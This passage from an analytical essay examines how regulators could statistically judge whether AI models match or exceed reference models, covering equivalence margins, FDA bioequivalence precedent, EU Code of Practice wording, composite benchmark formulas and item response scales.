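| 198 (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.2 | 9 | 8 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 2.0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1,900 | 1.0 | 3 | 2.6 |

The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin from 3 points to 1.5 raises it from about 1,900 to 7,600. A test that is too small can't show equivalence at all. If the margin is less than 1.645 standard errors, the confidence interval can't fit inside it even when the two scores are identical. For two models that disagree this often, a three-point margin requires at least about 600 questions to avoid this problem, so SWE-bench Verified, which has 500, can't establish that they are equivalent.

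Knopov and Shvai describe a real case of this kind. An earlier study by Knopov compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The results differed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was within the study's margin of 0.01, but the test did not establish equivalence. They calculate that it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. Even two identical methods would have needed 12 runs each.

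The assumption of 20% disagreement suits fairly close relatives. Two models that each score 80%, but whose mistakes are unrelated, would disagree on 32% of questions and need about 3,000 for a three-point margin. Compressed copies are easier to compare with their originals. Singh found a median disagreement of 4.8% on GPQA for such copies, and at that rate 198 questions would support a margin of about 4.6 points. (Singh's own tables of required questions use 0.842 where an equivalence test needs 1.282, so they give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%.)

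The figure of 1,900 questions is also optimistic because it assumes the models are truly equal. If B is actually one point behind A, it is only two points from the margin, and the test needs about 3,100 questions.

Repeating a benchmark averages out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't add questions. Ten runs of GPQA-Diamond still cover only 198 questions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reported equivalence from three runs of each condition with random sampling turned off, but acknowledges that the runs weren't independent samples because they differed only through small irregularities in the hardware and software. Treating nearly identical runs as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is.

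### How drug regulators set their margin

For decades, drug regulators have used equivalence tests to make legal decisions. A company seeking to sell a generic drug in the United States generally has to show that the drug is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that the body absorbs both at a similar rate and to a similar extent. The statutory definition, quoted in FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), requires that the rate and extent of absorption "not show a significant difference".

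Read literally, those words would let a company pass by running a study too small to detect a difference. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, instead recommends two one-sided tests, as it has since 1992. In a typical study, healthy volunteers take both drugs on separate occasions, and researchers measure the total amount of each drug that reaches the blood and its peak concentration. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) says that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' averages should usually lie between 80% and 125%.

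Because the whole interval must fit within the limits, a generic in practice has to be closer to the original than the 20% difference people sometimes think is allowed. A generic with an estimated ratio of 85% and an interval from 78% to 93% would fail, because the interval extends below 80%. The limits are 80% and 125%, which are not equally far from 100%, because 80% is 1 divided by 1.25 and the result is then the same whichever drug is on top of the ratio.

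FDA chose the number. Its 2001 guidance attributes the limits to "a clinical judgment" that a product outside them should be denied access to the market, and *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), its draft revision, repeats this. Practitioners on the PharmPK mailing list have offered other origins, including the tolerances that manufacturers already had for the dose in each tablet, and custom that predated written rules. These accounts are informal but compatible with FDA's, since a regulator may well have judged a customary figure safe enough to keep.

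A regulator comparing AI models could copy several features of this system. The agency, not the applicant, chose the margin. It published the margin in advance and applied it to a broad range of drugs, so a company can design its study around a known target. Applicants must also submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including failed ones. Without such a rule, a company could repeat a study until it passed by luck, and an AI provider could do the same with benchmarks at much lower cost.

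FDA does let the limits widen in one situation, when a drug is highly variable, meaning that the same person absorbs noticeably different amounts on different occasions (30% or more, by FDA's measure). The limits can then scale with the variability of the original drug. Unlike the noisy margin, these limits depend on variability in the drug itself, which patients taking the original already live with. The study has to measure that variability by giving the original to the same people more than once, so an applicant can't gain wider limits by recruiting fewer volunteers.

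Omar and colleagues use a similar idea in their test for replacing human labellers. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10% of the level already present among the human labellers. An AI regulator could likewise set a margin that allows for variation in the reference model's own results across repeated runs, but it shouldn't widen the margin to make up for a short benchmark.

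FDA's final guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), replaced the 2001 text in May 2026. It covers highly variable drugs and drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, for which small changes in dose can be dangerous. So even a mature system with one well-known margin needs special treatment for products where that margin would be too strict or too lax.

### What should fix the margin

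AI researchers have begun to use equivalence tests regularly, and their 2026 papers give very different reasons for their margins. Many rely on convention. An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, compared exam questions written by AI with official ones, using a margin of 0.2 standard deviations because researchers conventionally regard smaller differences as trivial. An adds that a margin of 0.1 would have needed impractically large samples. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of three points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was also about 0.2 standard deviations and partly because human raters typically disagree by more.

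Others compare the margin with a difference already known to matter. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested all 28 pairs among eight leading models with a margin of five points. It justified that margin by citing the gap of 30 to 48 points between this group and the next tier, and it repeated the analysis with margins of three and seven. Knopov and Shvai base the margin on the decision to be made. In their case, a gain of less than 0.01 wouldn't have justified adopting a more complicated method.

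The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared several versions of a small language model by how well they predicted text, using three margins on the same data. At the strictest margin, 0.02, 5 of 10 pairs were equivalent. At 0.03, all 10 were. The paper also included a version with a different design to check that the test could detect a real difference. That version differed from the best of the others by 0.025 to 0.041, so it was not equivalent at the 0.03 margin. At the widest margin, 0.05, it would have counted as equivalent.

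Models can therefore be detectably different and still equivalent, if the difference between them is distinguishable from zero but smaller than the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small specialised model with GPT-4o mini, using listeners' ratings on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. This excludes zero, so the models differ at that level of confidence, but it lies within the margin of 0.25. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared how well each model solved the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean, with a margin of ten points set in advance. The results counted as equivalent even though the gaps between the languages were as large as five points.

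With enough questions, a test will find some difference between almost any two models. The law has to specify which differences matter, because a significance test can't determine that. A lawyer may find it hard to accept that two models are comparable when the losing side can truthfully say that the tests found a difference.

The margin should be based on harm. For a clause that exempts models "no more capable" than a reference model, it should be smaller than any increase in capability that would materially raise the risk. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin that was too wide. It used five points to argue that a model's preferences weren't affecting its accuracy, but elsewhere treated a five-point difference as evidence of such an effect. The paper concedes that its finding of equivalence was therefore compatible with the effect it was meant to rule out.

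Nobody knows how many points on a hacking benchmark make an attack materially more likely. The FDA had better evidence, because doctors have long experience of how patients respond to different doses. A regulator can still reason from known models, as *Response drift across frontier large language models* does. Suppose the reference model scores 31 on a test of exploiting software flaws, and security specialists agree that a later model, which scored 46, gave attackers materially more help. A margin of three points would allow a fifth of that increase. The fraction is a judgement, but experts can use evidence to argue about it, which they can't do with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations.

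The margin's scale also matters. A three-point rise is modest when it goes from 50% to 53%, but when it goes from 2% to 5%, the model succeeds two and a half times as often. For rare and dangerous successes, a ratio like FDA's may reflect the harm better than a fixed number of points.

Cost should affect how much testing is reasonable, but not the margin. If the potential harm justifies a three-point margin and a provider can afford only 500 questions, too few to test for that margin, the provider lacks the evidence for an exemption. Widening the margin to six points would make the test affordable, but it would also change what the law protects. This is harsh on providers when no larger benchmark exists, but they can still do the full assessment.

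The margin for "match or exceed" should account for costs to developers, because under that clause they are part of the harm. A wide margin there brings in models further below the frontier, which means more paperwork for their developers and more protection for the public. Under "no more capable", a wide margin exempts more models from scrutiny. There is no reason to expect the same three-point margin to suit both clauses. Senn (2001), in *Statistical issues in bioequivalence*, argued that confusion over the purpose of bioequivalence trials had contributed to the controversies about them, and the same could easily happen with comparisons of AI models.

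A conventional margin is a reasonable fallback when the evidence about harm is thin, mainly because neither side chose it for the case at hand. Whatever the source of the margin, testers should publish the whole interval, as Knopov and Shvai recommend, so that anyone who prefers another margin can apply it. An equivalence test also makes a negative result far more useful to a regulator, because it puts an upper limit on the effect instead of only reporting that none was found. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, for example, Ferrara (2026) used one to put an upper limit on any ability models had to report changes made to their own internal workings.

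### Testing the Code's "lower than or equal to" rule

The EU's Code of Practice allows none of a new model's scores to exceed the reference model's by more than a "negligible margin of error". Under this rule, a model exactly as capable as its reference can fail by chance. With no margin, it would have about an even chance of passing each benchmark, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.5^10) of passing ten independent ones.

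If the provider instead allows each score to exceed the reference by up to 1.645 standard errors, an equally capable model passes each benchmark 95% of the time and all ten about 60% of the time. Scores on real benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so the true chance of passing all ten would be somewhat higher in both cases.

An's study used a similarly strict rule. It rated the exam questions on 24 criteria and defined "strict similarity" as equivalence on all of them. No analysis met that standard, with only 9 to 12 criteria passing in each. Ten criteria failed in every analysis, which suggests that the failures were mostly due to real differences rather than chance.

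The allowance of 1.645 standard errors makes it possible to pass the Code's rule, but it is again a hidden margin. With 50 questions, the new model could pass while scoring ten points higher than the reference, a difference nobody would ordinarily call "negligible". The allowance permits this even though the Code expressly requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for the benchmark comparison too.

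The two phrases can be reconciled if they describe different quantities. "Negligible" can limit how much the true capability may increase under the rule, and the "safety margin" can be the allowance for uncertainty that the provider must add to the new model's observed lead before comparing it with that limit. This is the one-sided test for "no more capable", in which the upper end of the 90% interval must stay below a fixed margin. The table compares the results, assuming 20% disagreement and a fixed margin of three points.

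| Questions | If the allowance is 1.645 standard errors, the new model may score | If the margin is fixed at three points, the new model must score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | up to 10.4 points higher | at least 7.4 points lower |
| 198 | up to 5.2 points higher | at least 2.2 points lower |
| 500 | up to 3.3 points higher | at least 0.3 points lower |
| 1,900 | up to 1.7 points higher | no more than 1.3 points higher |

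A provider gains by running a larger test under the fixed margin, but by running a smaller one under the allowance based on standard errors. The Code supports the fixed margin, since one of its recitals requires readers to interpret all its measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. A reading that rewards providers for running smaller tests would work against that aim.

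A model that truly equals its reference can easily fail under the fixed margin. If each of ten tests has 80% power, an equal model passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that rate to 80% would take about 3,000 questions per benchmark. That is hard to reconcile with the Code's request for "light-weight" benchmarks, although thousands of multiple-choice questions may still be cheap to run.

But the exemption is most useful for smaller relatives of a model the provider has already assessed, and these are usually weaker. A model that is truly five points weaker on all ten benchmarks would pass about 91% of the time with only 500 questions per benchmark. The test also protects the public well, because a new model that is three or more points better on even one benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing that benchmark, and therefore of passing the whole comparison.

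The provider that wanted to exempt model B for cyber offence hoped to treat B's two-point lead over its reference model at exploiting software flaws as measurement error. If the test had 500 questions, the interval runs from 1.3 points lower to 5.3 points higher. The lead could be measurement error, but B could also be five points better, so it fails with a three-point margin. With 1,900 questions, the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points higher, and B still fails because it could be more than three points better.

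If the two-point lead persisted, the provider would need about 5,400 questions to show that the true lead was under three points. It would probably do better to rely on the Code's allowance for minor increases. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used 542 tasks to test whether compressed programming models were no more than three points worse than larger versions. For two of the model sizes, the p-value was 0.051, so they narrowly failed the test, which had a limit of 0.05. A researcher can report such a result and let readers judge, but a provider claiming an exemption needs a pass-or-fail rule fixed in advance.

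## Choose the benchmarks and combine the results

Two models can score the same on one benchmark and very differently on another, so a three-point margin means little until someone has chosen the benchmarks. The main choice is between tests of general capability, such as science questions and programming tasks, and tests of a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers.

### General capability and particular dangers

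In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot was preparing to publish the weights (the trained parameters) of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that anyone could download it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during training. Moonshot therefore removed security-related material from two stages of training, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained on all the material. In Moonshot's in-house test, each model received the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choosing.

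Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of programming agents, the released model scored 65.7%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who looked only at Terminal-Bench could fairly call the released model and Claude Opus 5.5 comparable, but would miss the reduction in hacking skills that Moonshot reported.

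The drop may not reflect a real loss of ability. The scores that Constantin gives for the hacking test all fit a test with 21 tasks, including 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 (7 solved) and 85.7% for a model from the rival company DeepSeek (18 solved). Moonshot may have used more tasks, but if there were 21, the model solved only two fewer without the material (17 instead of 19), which could easily be chance. The rise from Kimi K3's 7 tasks to the released model's 17 is too large to be chance, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

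Kimi K3 itself is a clearer case. When it came out in July 2026, it placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general ranking by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested its hacking ability and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their tests included ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi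 K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that it was also far behind in mathematics.

A model can also be more dangerous than you would expect from its general scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a leading US model from December 2025, but as good at hacking as one from February 2026.

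Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Vanschoren proposes cheap tests of general capability for every model, followed by tests of particular dangers for models that score above a threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. The first stage would also include quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, but not for hacking or weapons, so a mediocre model with unusual skill at either could miss the second stage.

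Tests of particular dangers are also scarcer. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI research. The study left out programming benchmarks and specialised tests such as ExploitBench, so the shortage is probably less severe for hacking than for loss of control.

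### How the list of tests decides the result

Even among general tests, the choice of benchmarks can determine whether two models count as comparable. DeepSeek's own figures showed its V4 Pro model about level with US models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. The table shows CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which V4 Pro appeared to match in DeepSeek's figures.

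| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 94 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 60 | 44 |
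| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 46 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |

V4 Pro scores an average of 1.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the five science and mathematics benchmarks, and 13 points lower on the other four. Using only accurate scores, a provider could therefore advertise V4 Pro as equal to Opus 4.6 by choosing the first group, or show that it was no more capable by choosing the second.

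CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which rules out this kind of selection. A legal test needs the same precaution, and it should also justify each benchmark by its relevance to the clause. For a clause about cyberattacks, for example, the three mathematics competitions on CAISI's list would be excessive, and they would make up a third of a simple average of the nine scores.

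### The Joint Research Centre formula

The most developed proposal for the AI Act's "match or exceed" test combines scores from several benchmarks into one number. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren present it in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which they wrote as outside experts advising the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission hasn't adopted the proposal.

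Hobbhahn and colleagues start with criteria for choosing benchmarks. A benchmark should be widely accepted, as indicated by signs such as more than 100 citations or regular use by developers. It should measure general capabilities or add a skill that the other benchmarks don't cover. It should be public, and setting it up and running it should cost no more than about $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. It also shouldn't be saturated, meaning the best models' scores are too close to the maximum to tell the models apart.

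These criteria favour tests that are cheap and popular. That is defensible for Article 51 of the Act, whose definition concerns the overall capabilities of the most advanced models. They would be poor criteria for the Code of Practice, which requires a separate comparison for each danger. For example, the best available evidence on hacking might be a new test with only a dozen citations.

The proposed list has six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions on many subjects, GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, the top level of MATH has competition problems, and HumanEval has short programming exercises. The other two are subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, which test longer software and machine learning tasks. The SWE-bench subset would have only 50 tasks to save money, so a one-sided comparison based on it alone would need a margin of about 16 points.

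Hobbhahn and colleagues worked out an example with the first four benchmarks and 33 models. They combined the scores by principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many related measurements in a few numbers. The idea is familiar from school. If pupils who do well in physics also tend to do well in chemistry and mathematics, one overall mark captures most of the differences between them. The method finds the weights for that overall mark from the data:

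1. Put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. Otherwise, the benchmark with the most widely spread scores would dominate.
3. Find the weighted sum of the four columns that separates the 33 models as much as possible. This sum is the first principal component.
4. Convert the weights so that they apply to ordinary scores, and use them for any new model.

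With scores written as fractions, so that 70% is 0.70, the result is:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the table. The formula discards the other 31%, which mostly reflects models being stronger in some fields than in others.

GPQA has the largest weight because the 33 models' scores varied the least on it, not because anyone decided that science matters most. The four benchmarks count almost equally after rescaling, but the scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points on GPQA, compared with about 24 on HumanEval. The value of a point on GPQA therefore depends on which other models are in the table.

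Under this method, a model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model that the regulator chooses. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for illustration, which set the threshold at 0.99. They say that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025, and they recommend placing the threshold between the weakest model that counts as "most advanced" and the strongest that doesn't. This agrees with reading Article 51 as a comparison with the weakest model on the list, but the regulator still has to decide where the list ends.

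The proposal starts with a screening stage so that weak models don't have to be run on every test. A model is excluded if it scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, 40% on GPQA, or 45% on MATH, though these percentages are illustrative. Only the models that pass take the remaining tests and receive an overall score.

The screening can exclude a model that the formula would rate highly. Suppose a model specialises in mathematics and programming, and scores 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA, 95% on MATH and 97% on HumanEval. Its overall score would be about 2.5, far above GPT-4o and almost level with OpenAI's o1-mini, but it would be excluded at the first step because its MMLU-Pro score is one point below the cut-off. None of the 33 models in the example has this problem, but developers build specialised models, and a provider would have a reason to welcome a low MMLU-Pro score.

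### Testing the formula at its own threshold

The model just below the threshold is Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. The table shows how each benchmark contributes to the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Effect on Mistral Large's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 0.697 | −0.099 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.439 | 0.419 | −0.065 |
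| MATH, top level | 0.476 | 0.556 | +0.184 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 0.866 | −0.071 |
| Published overall score | 0.993 | 0.942 | −0.051 |

Mistral Large falls 0.05 short of the threshold, and three more correct answers among GPQA's 198 questions would have closed the gap. At a score of 42%, GPQA's standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, or about 0.12 on the overall scale after multiplying by the benchmark's weight of 3.27. The sampling error from the choice of questions on one benchmark is therefore more than twice the gap that decides Mistral Large's legal status.

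HumanEval has only 164 problems and adds an error of about 0.05. The other two benchmarks have more than 1,000 questions each and add little error. Together, the four produce a standard error of about 0.13. A model's score would have to be below about 0.78 or above about 1.20 for us to be 95% confident which side of the threshold it is on. Besides GPT-4o, three of the 33 models fall between those values: Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini.

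So little separates the two sides of the threshold that rounding the weights can change the result. With the weights printed to two decimal places, GPT-4o scores 0.98, which is below its own threshold of 0.99. A regulator could fix this by publishing the weights to more decimal places.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method's robustness by adding random noise to the scores, removing benchmarks and removing models, then comparing each new ranking of the models with the original. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of models are ordered differently. With noise of 2.5 percentage points on every score, tau was 0.966. They concluded that the approach was "sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", but called the analysis preliminary.

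The rankings are stable. A tau of 0.966 means that only nine of the 528 pairs formed by the 33 models changed places. But the order of most pairs was never in doubt, since no plausible amount of noise would put a weak model from 2023 above o3-mini. The legal question is which side of one line a model is on, not how all the models rank, and the pairs most likely to change places are close neighbours like Mistral Large and GPT-4o.

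Noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark moves the overall score by about 0.13, as much as sampling error does. If the threshold stayed fixed, that much noise would put Mistral Large above it more than a third of the time. The smallest noise setting that Hobbhahn and colleagues use is below the sampling error on GPQA, which is 3.5 points, although they describe even that setting as a big perturbation.

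Removing a benchmark has a similar effect. It reverses the order of only 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs, depending on the benchmark. But if the other weights stay the same, removing any one of MMLU-Pro, GPQA or HumanEval puts Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4o, while removing MATH puts it much further behind. A committee that had chosen three of these four benchmarks, for equally good reasons, would probably have classified Mistral Large differently.

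The method is most robust to removing models from the table. With 20 of the 33 removed, tau averaged 0.978. This is reassuring because some of the data are plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1's scores are far too low because of how it was run. The table also lists Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on the hardest MATH problems, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the table as a proof of concept and say a real one would need much more rigour.

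A more basic problem, which perfect data wouldn't fix, is that the formula adds the scores, so strength in one field makes up for weakness in another. A gain of 10 points on GPQA raises the combined score by 0.327, and a loss of 14 points on MATH cancels it. But if the clause concerns chemical or biological weapons, the gain matters more than the loss, because knowledge of science is more useful for such weapons than skill at competition mathematics.

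Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which the regulator averages the scores or chooses its own weights. In a plain average, Mistral Large is only a third of a percentage point behind GPT-4o. If the regulator chose the weights openly, somebody would at least be responsible for them, and the regulator could give more weight to the fields it cares about.

The formula would be much easier to defend with a margin. For a one-sided comparison with 80% power, the margin would have to be about 0.32, equivalent to a model scoring about three points lower on each of the four benchmarks. A test using GPQA alone would need a margin of eight points, so combining benchmarks makes the test more precise. With this margin, the regulator could treat models well below the threshold as outside the class and spend its money on extra questions for the few that are close to it.

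### Item response models

Another drawback of fixed weights is that the formula treats a rise from 50% to 60% on GPQA the same as a rise from 85% to 95%. The second is a bigger achievement because it eliminates two-thirds of the model's remaining errors, which are usually on the hardest questions.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each question along with the capability of each candidate. It can compare pupils who took different exams, as long as enough others took both. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which every model has one capability number and every task has one difficulty number. On CAISI's scale, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is:

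Probability = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability) ÷ 400))

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Each extra 400 points of capability multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points and Opus 4.6 999 points. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 1,260 points, about 93%.

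Suppose a regulator treats two models as similar if they are within 100 points of each other on this scale. On tasks where one model succeeds half the time, the other would then succeed at most 64% of the time. CAISI gave GPT-5.4 mini 749 points, 51 fewer than V4 Pro. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from 6 to 96 points. The models would narrowly pass an equivalence test with this margin, even though V4 Pro is detectably better, but they would fail with a margin of 50 points.

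The same conversion can be applied to model C, whose average score in mathematics, software and languages was 2.7 points below that of R, the weakest of three leading models. If each field counts equally, C is roughly 40 points behind R on this scale. R would solve about 56% of the tasks that C solves half the time. A regulator can judge the importance of that difference more easily than that of a 2.7-point gap in average scores.

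The best-known index of this kind is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on a single scale. The index can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even though no single test suits both. Its units are arbitrary, and in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. A court would probably find those scores easier to understand.

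These indexes are better than fixed weights for a "match or exceed" clause, but they still reduce a model to one number. The simple version assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 don't fit that assumption, because V4 Pro is slightly better at competition mathematics and much worse at hacking. The index averages over such differences, and whoever builds it again chooses the weights. CAISI sensibly gave each of its five fields equal weight, so that three mathematics competitions wouldn't count for more than two programming tests, but that choice has no particular basis in law.

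Two indexes built by the same method may not be comparable either. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the organisation, Anthropic has adapted Epoch's index for internal use by adding hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Few of the results overlap with Epoch's, so the internal scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A company whose safety policy referred to its own index couldn't simply look up a rival's score on the public one.

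An index also needs enough tasks of the right difficulty. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's hacking capability from ExploitBench alone, and they warn that the estimate has a wider confidence interval than those for other models, which were given more tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark whose questions are all similarly difficult is very sensitive to differences between models near that level, but insensitive to differences between models well above or below it. Varying the difficulty lets the benchmark compare models across a wider range of capability, but leaves fewer questions at each level.

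A test for a legal threshold only needs to be precise near the reference model's level of capability. In the simple item response model, a task provides the most information about an AI model's capability when the model has a 50% chance of solving it. A task that it solves 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information, so a regulator would need about five times as many of these tasks for the same precision. Regulators should therefore choose tasks that the reference model solves about half the time. Hobbhahn and colleagues' criteria require only that a benchmark not be saturated, which is a much weaker condition.

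### Gaps measured in months

CAISI also expresses its results as a time lag. It plots the capability of the strongest models against their release dates and estimates how long ago the US frontier reached the new model's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI reported a lag of eight months.

The lag in months depends heavily on the tests, although politicians and journalists understand months more readily than points, and the AI Act's definition refers to a moving frontier. UK AISI used 70 hacking tasks and found V4 Pro level with Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). That is a lag of about five months. CAISI's figure covers five fields and UK AISI's only one, so both may be right, but V4 Pro would meet a legal test of "within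 six months of the frontier" on UK AISI's figure and fail it on CAISI's.

A margin set in months also permits a larger or smaller capability gap as progress speeds up or slows down. On CAISI's scale, the frontier rose from about 800 points to 1,260 in roughly eight months, or about 58 points a month. At that rate, a model three months behind the frontier trails it by about 170 points. On a task that the trailing model solves half the time, the leading model succeeds 73% of the time. If progress became twice as fast, the same three-month margin would permit a gap of about 345 points without any change in the law, and the leading model would succeed 88% of the time on such a task.

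### Capability profiles and matching answers

Another study for the Joint Research Centre keeps more of the detail. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) offer two ways to measure how far a modified model's behaviour differs from the original's, to help decide when a provider has changed a model so much that the AI Act should treat it as a new one.

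The first is a *capability profile*, which records how difficult a task a model can handle in each of four cognitive domains. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend comparing two profiles by adding up the sizes of the differences in all four domains, whether they are gains or losses. One advantage is that successive changes add up, as long as they don't move the same capability in opposite directions. They also consider using only the largest difference.

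The choice between the total difference and the largest single difference can matter a great deal. Suppose the original model is at level 4 in all four domains. One modified version gains half a level in two domains and loses half a level in the other two. A second version gains two levels in one domain and is otherwise unchanged. The total difference is two levels for both versions, but the largest single difference is half a level for the first and two levels for the second. A regulator worried about a sudden jump in one capability would want to use the largest single difference.

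The other measure is *answer agreement*, which compares the models question by question. Pacchiardi and colleagues use a statistic called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probability agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest case, the observed agreement is the share of questions on which the models choose the same option. The full version uses the probabilities each model assigns to all the options. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

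Two models that each score 80% on four-option questions would, by chance, both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually choose the same option on 90% of the questions, they make many of the same mistakes, and CAPA is 0.71. If they agree on 68%, which is barely more than expected by chance, CAPA is only 0.08, even though their scores are the same.

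Either measure can show a match when the other does not. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 questions at one difficulty level, but they have only 36 solved questions in common. Their profiles match at that level, but their answers agree no more than chance would predict.

For the opposite case, suppose a benchmark has 950 ordinary questions and 50 very hard ones. A modified model gives the same answers as the original to all the ordinary questions, but solves 40 of the hard ones, compared with 5 for the original. The models could still agree on up to 96.5% of the questions. A regulator judging by agreement would think they were nearly identical, even though success on the hard questions rose from 10% to 80%. That mistake would be dangerous if the hard questions test abilities that matter for building a weapon.

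Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because general-purpose models do many kinds of task, and because agreement depends more than profiles do on the choice of benchmark. They concede that a profile can miss a modification that improves a model at only a few specific tasks, and that agreement on a specialised benchmark would detect it better. They set no threshold for either measure, leaving that decision to policymakers.

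### Which method suits which clause

| Method | At least as capable | No more capable | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Research Centre formula | As a first filter, with a margin | Unsuitable | Too crude |
| Item response scale | Well suited | Only within one danger | Overall capability only |
| Gap in months | As supporting evidence | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Capability profile | Too strict if every domain must match | By the largest increase | By the total difference |
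| Answer agreement | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | To help identify copies |

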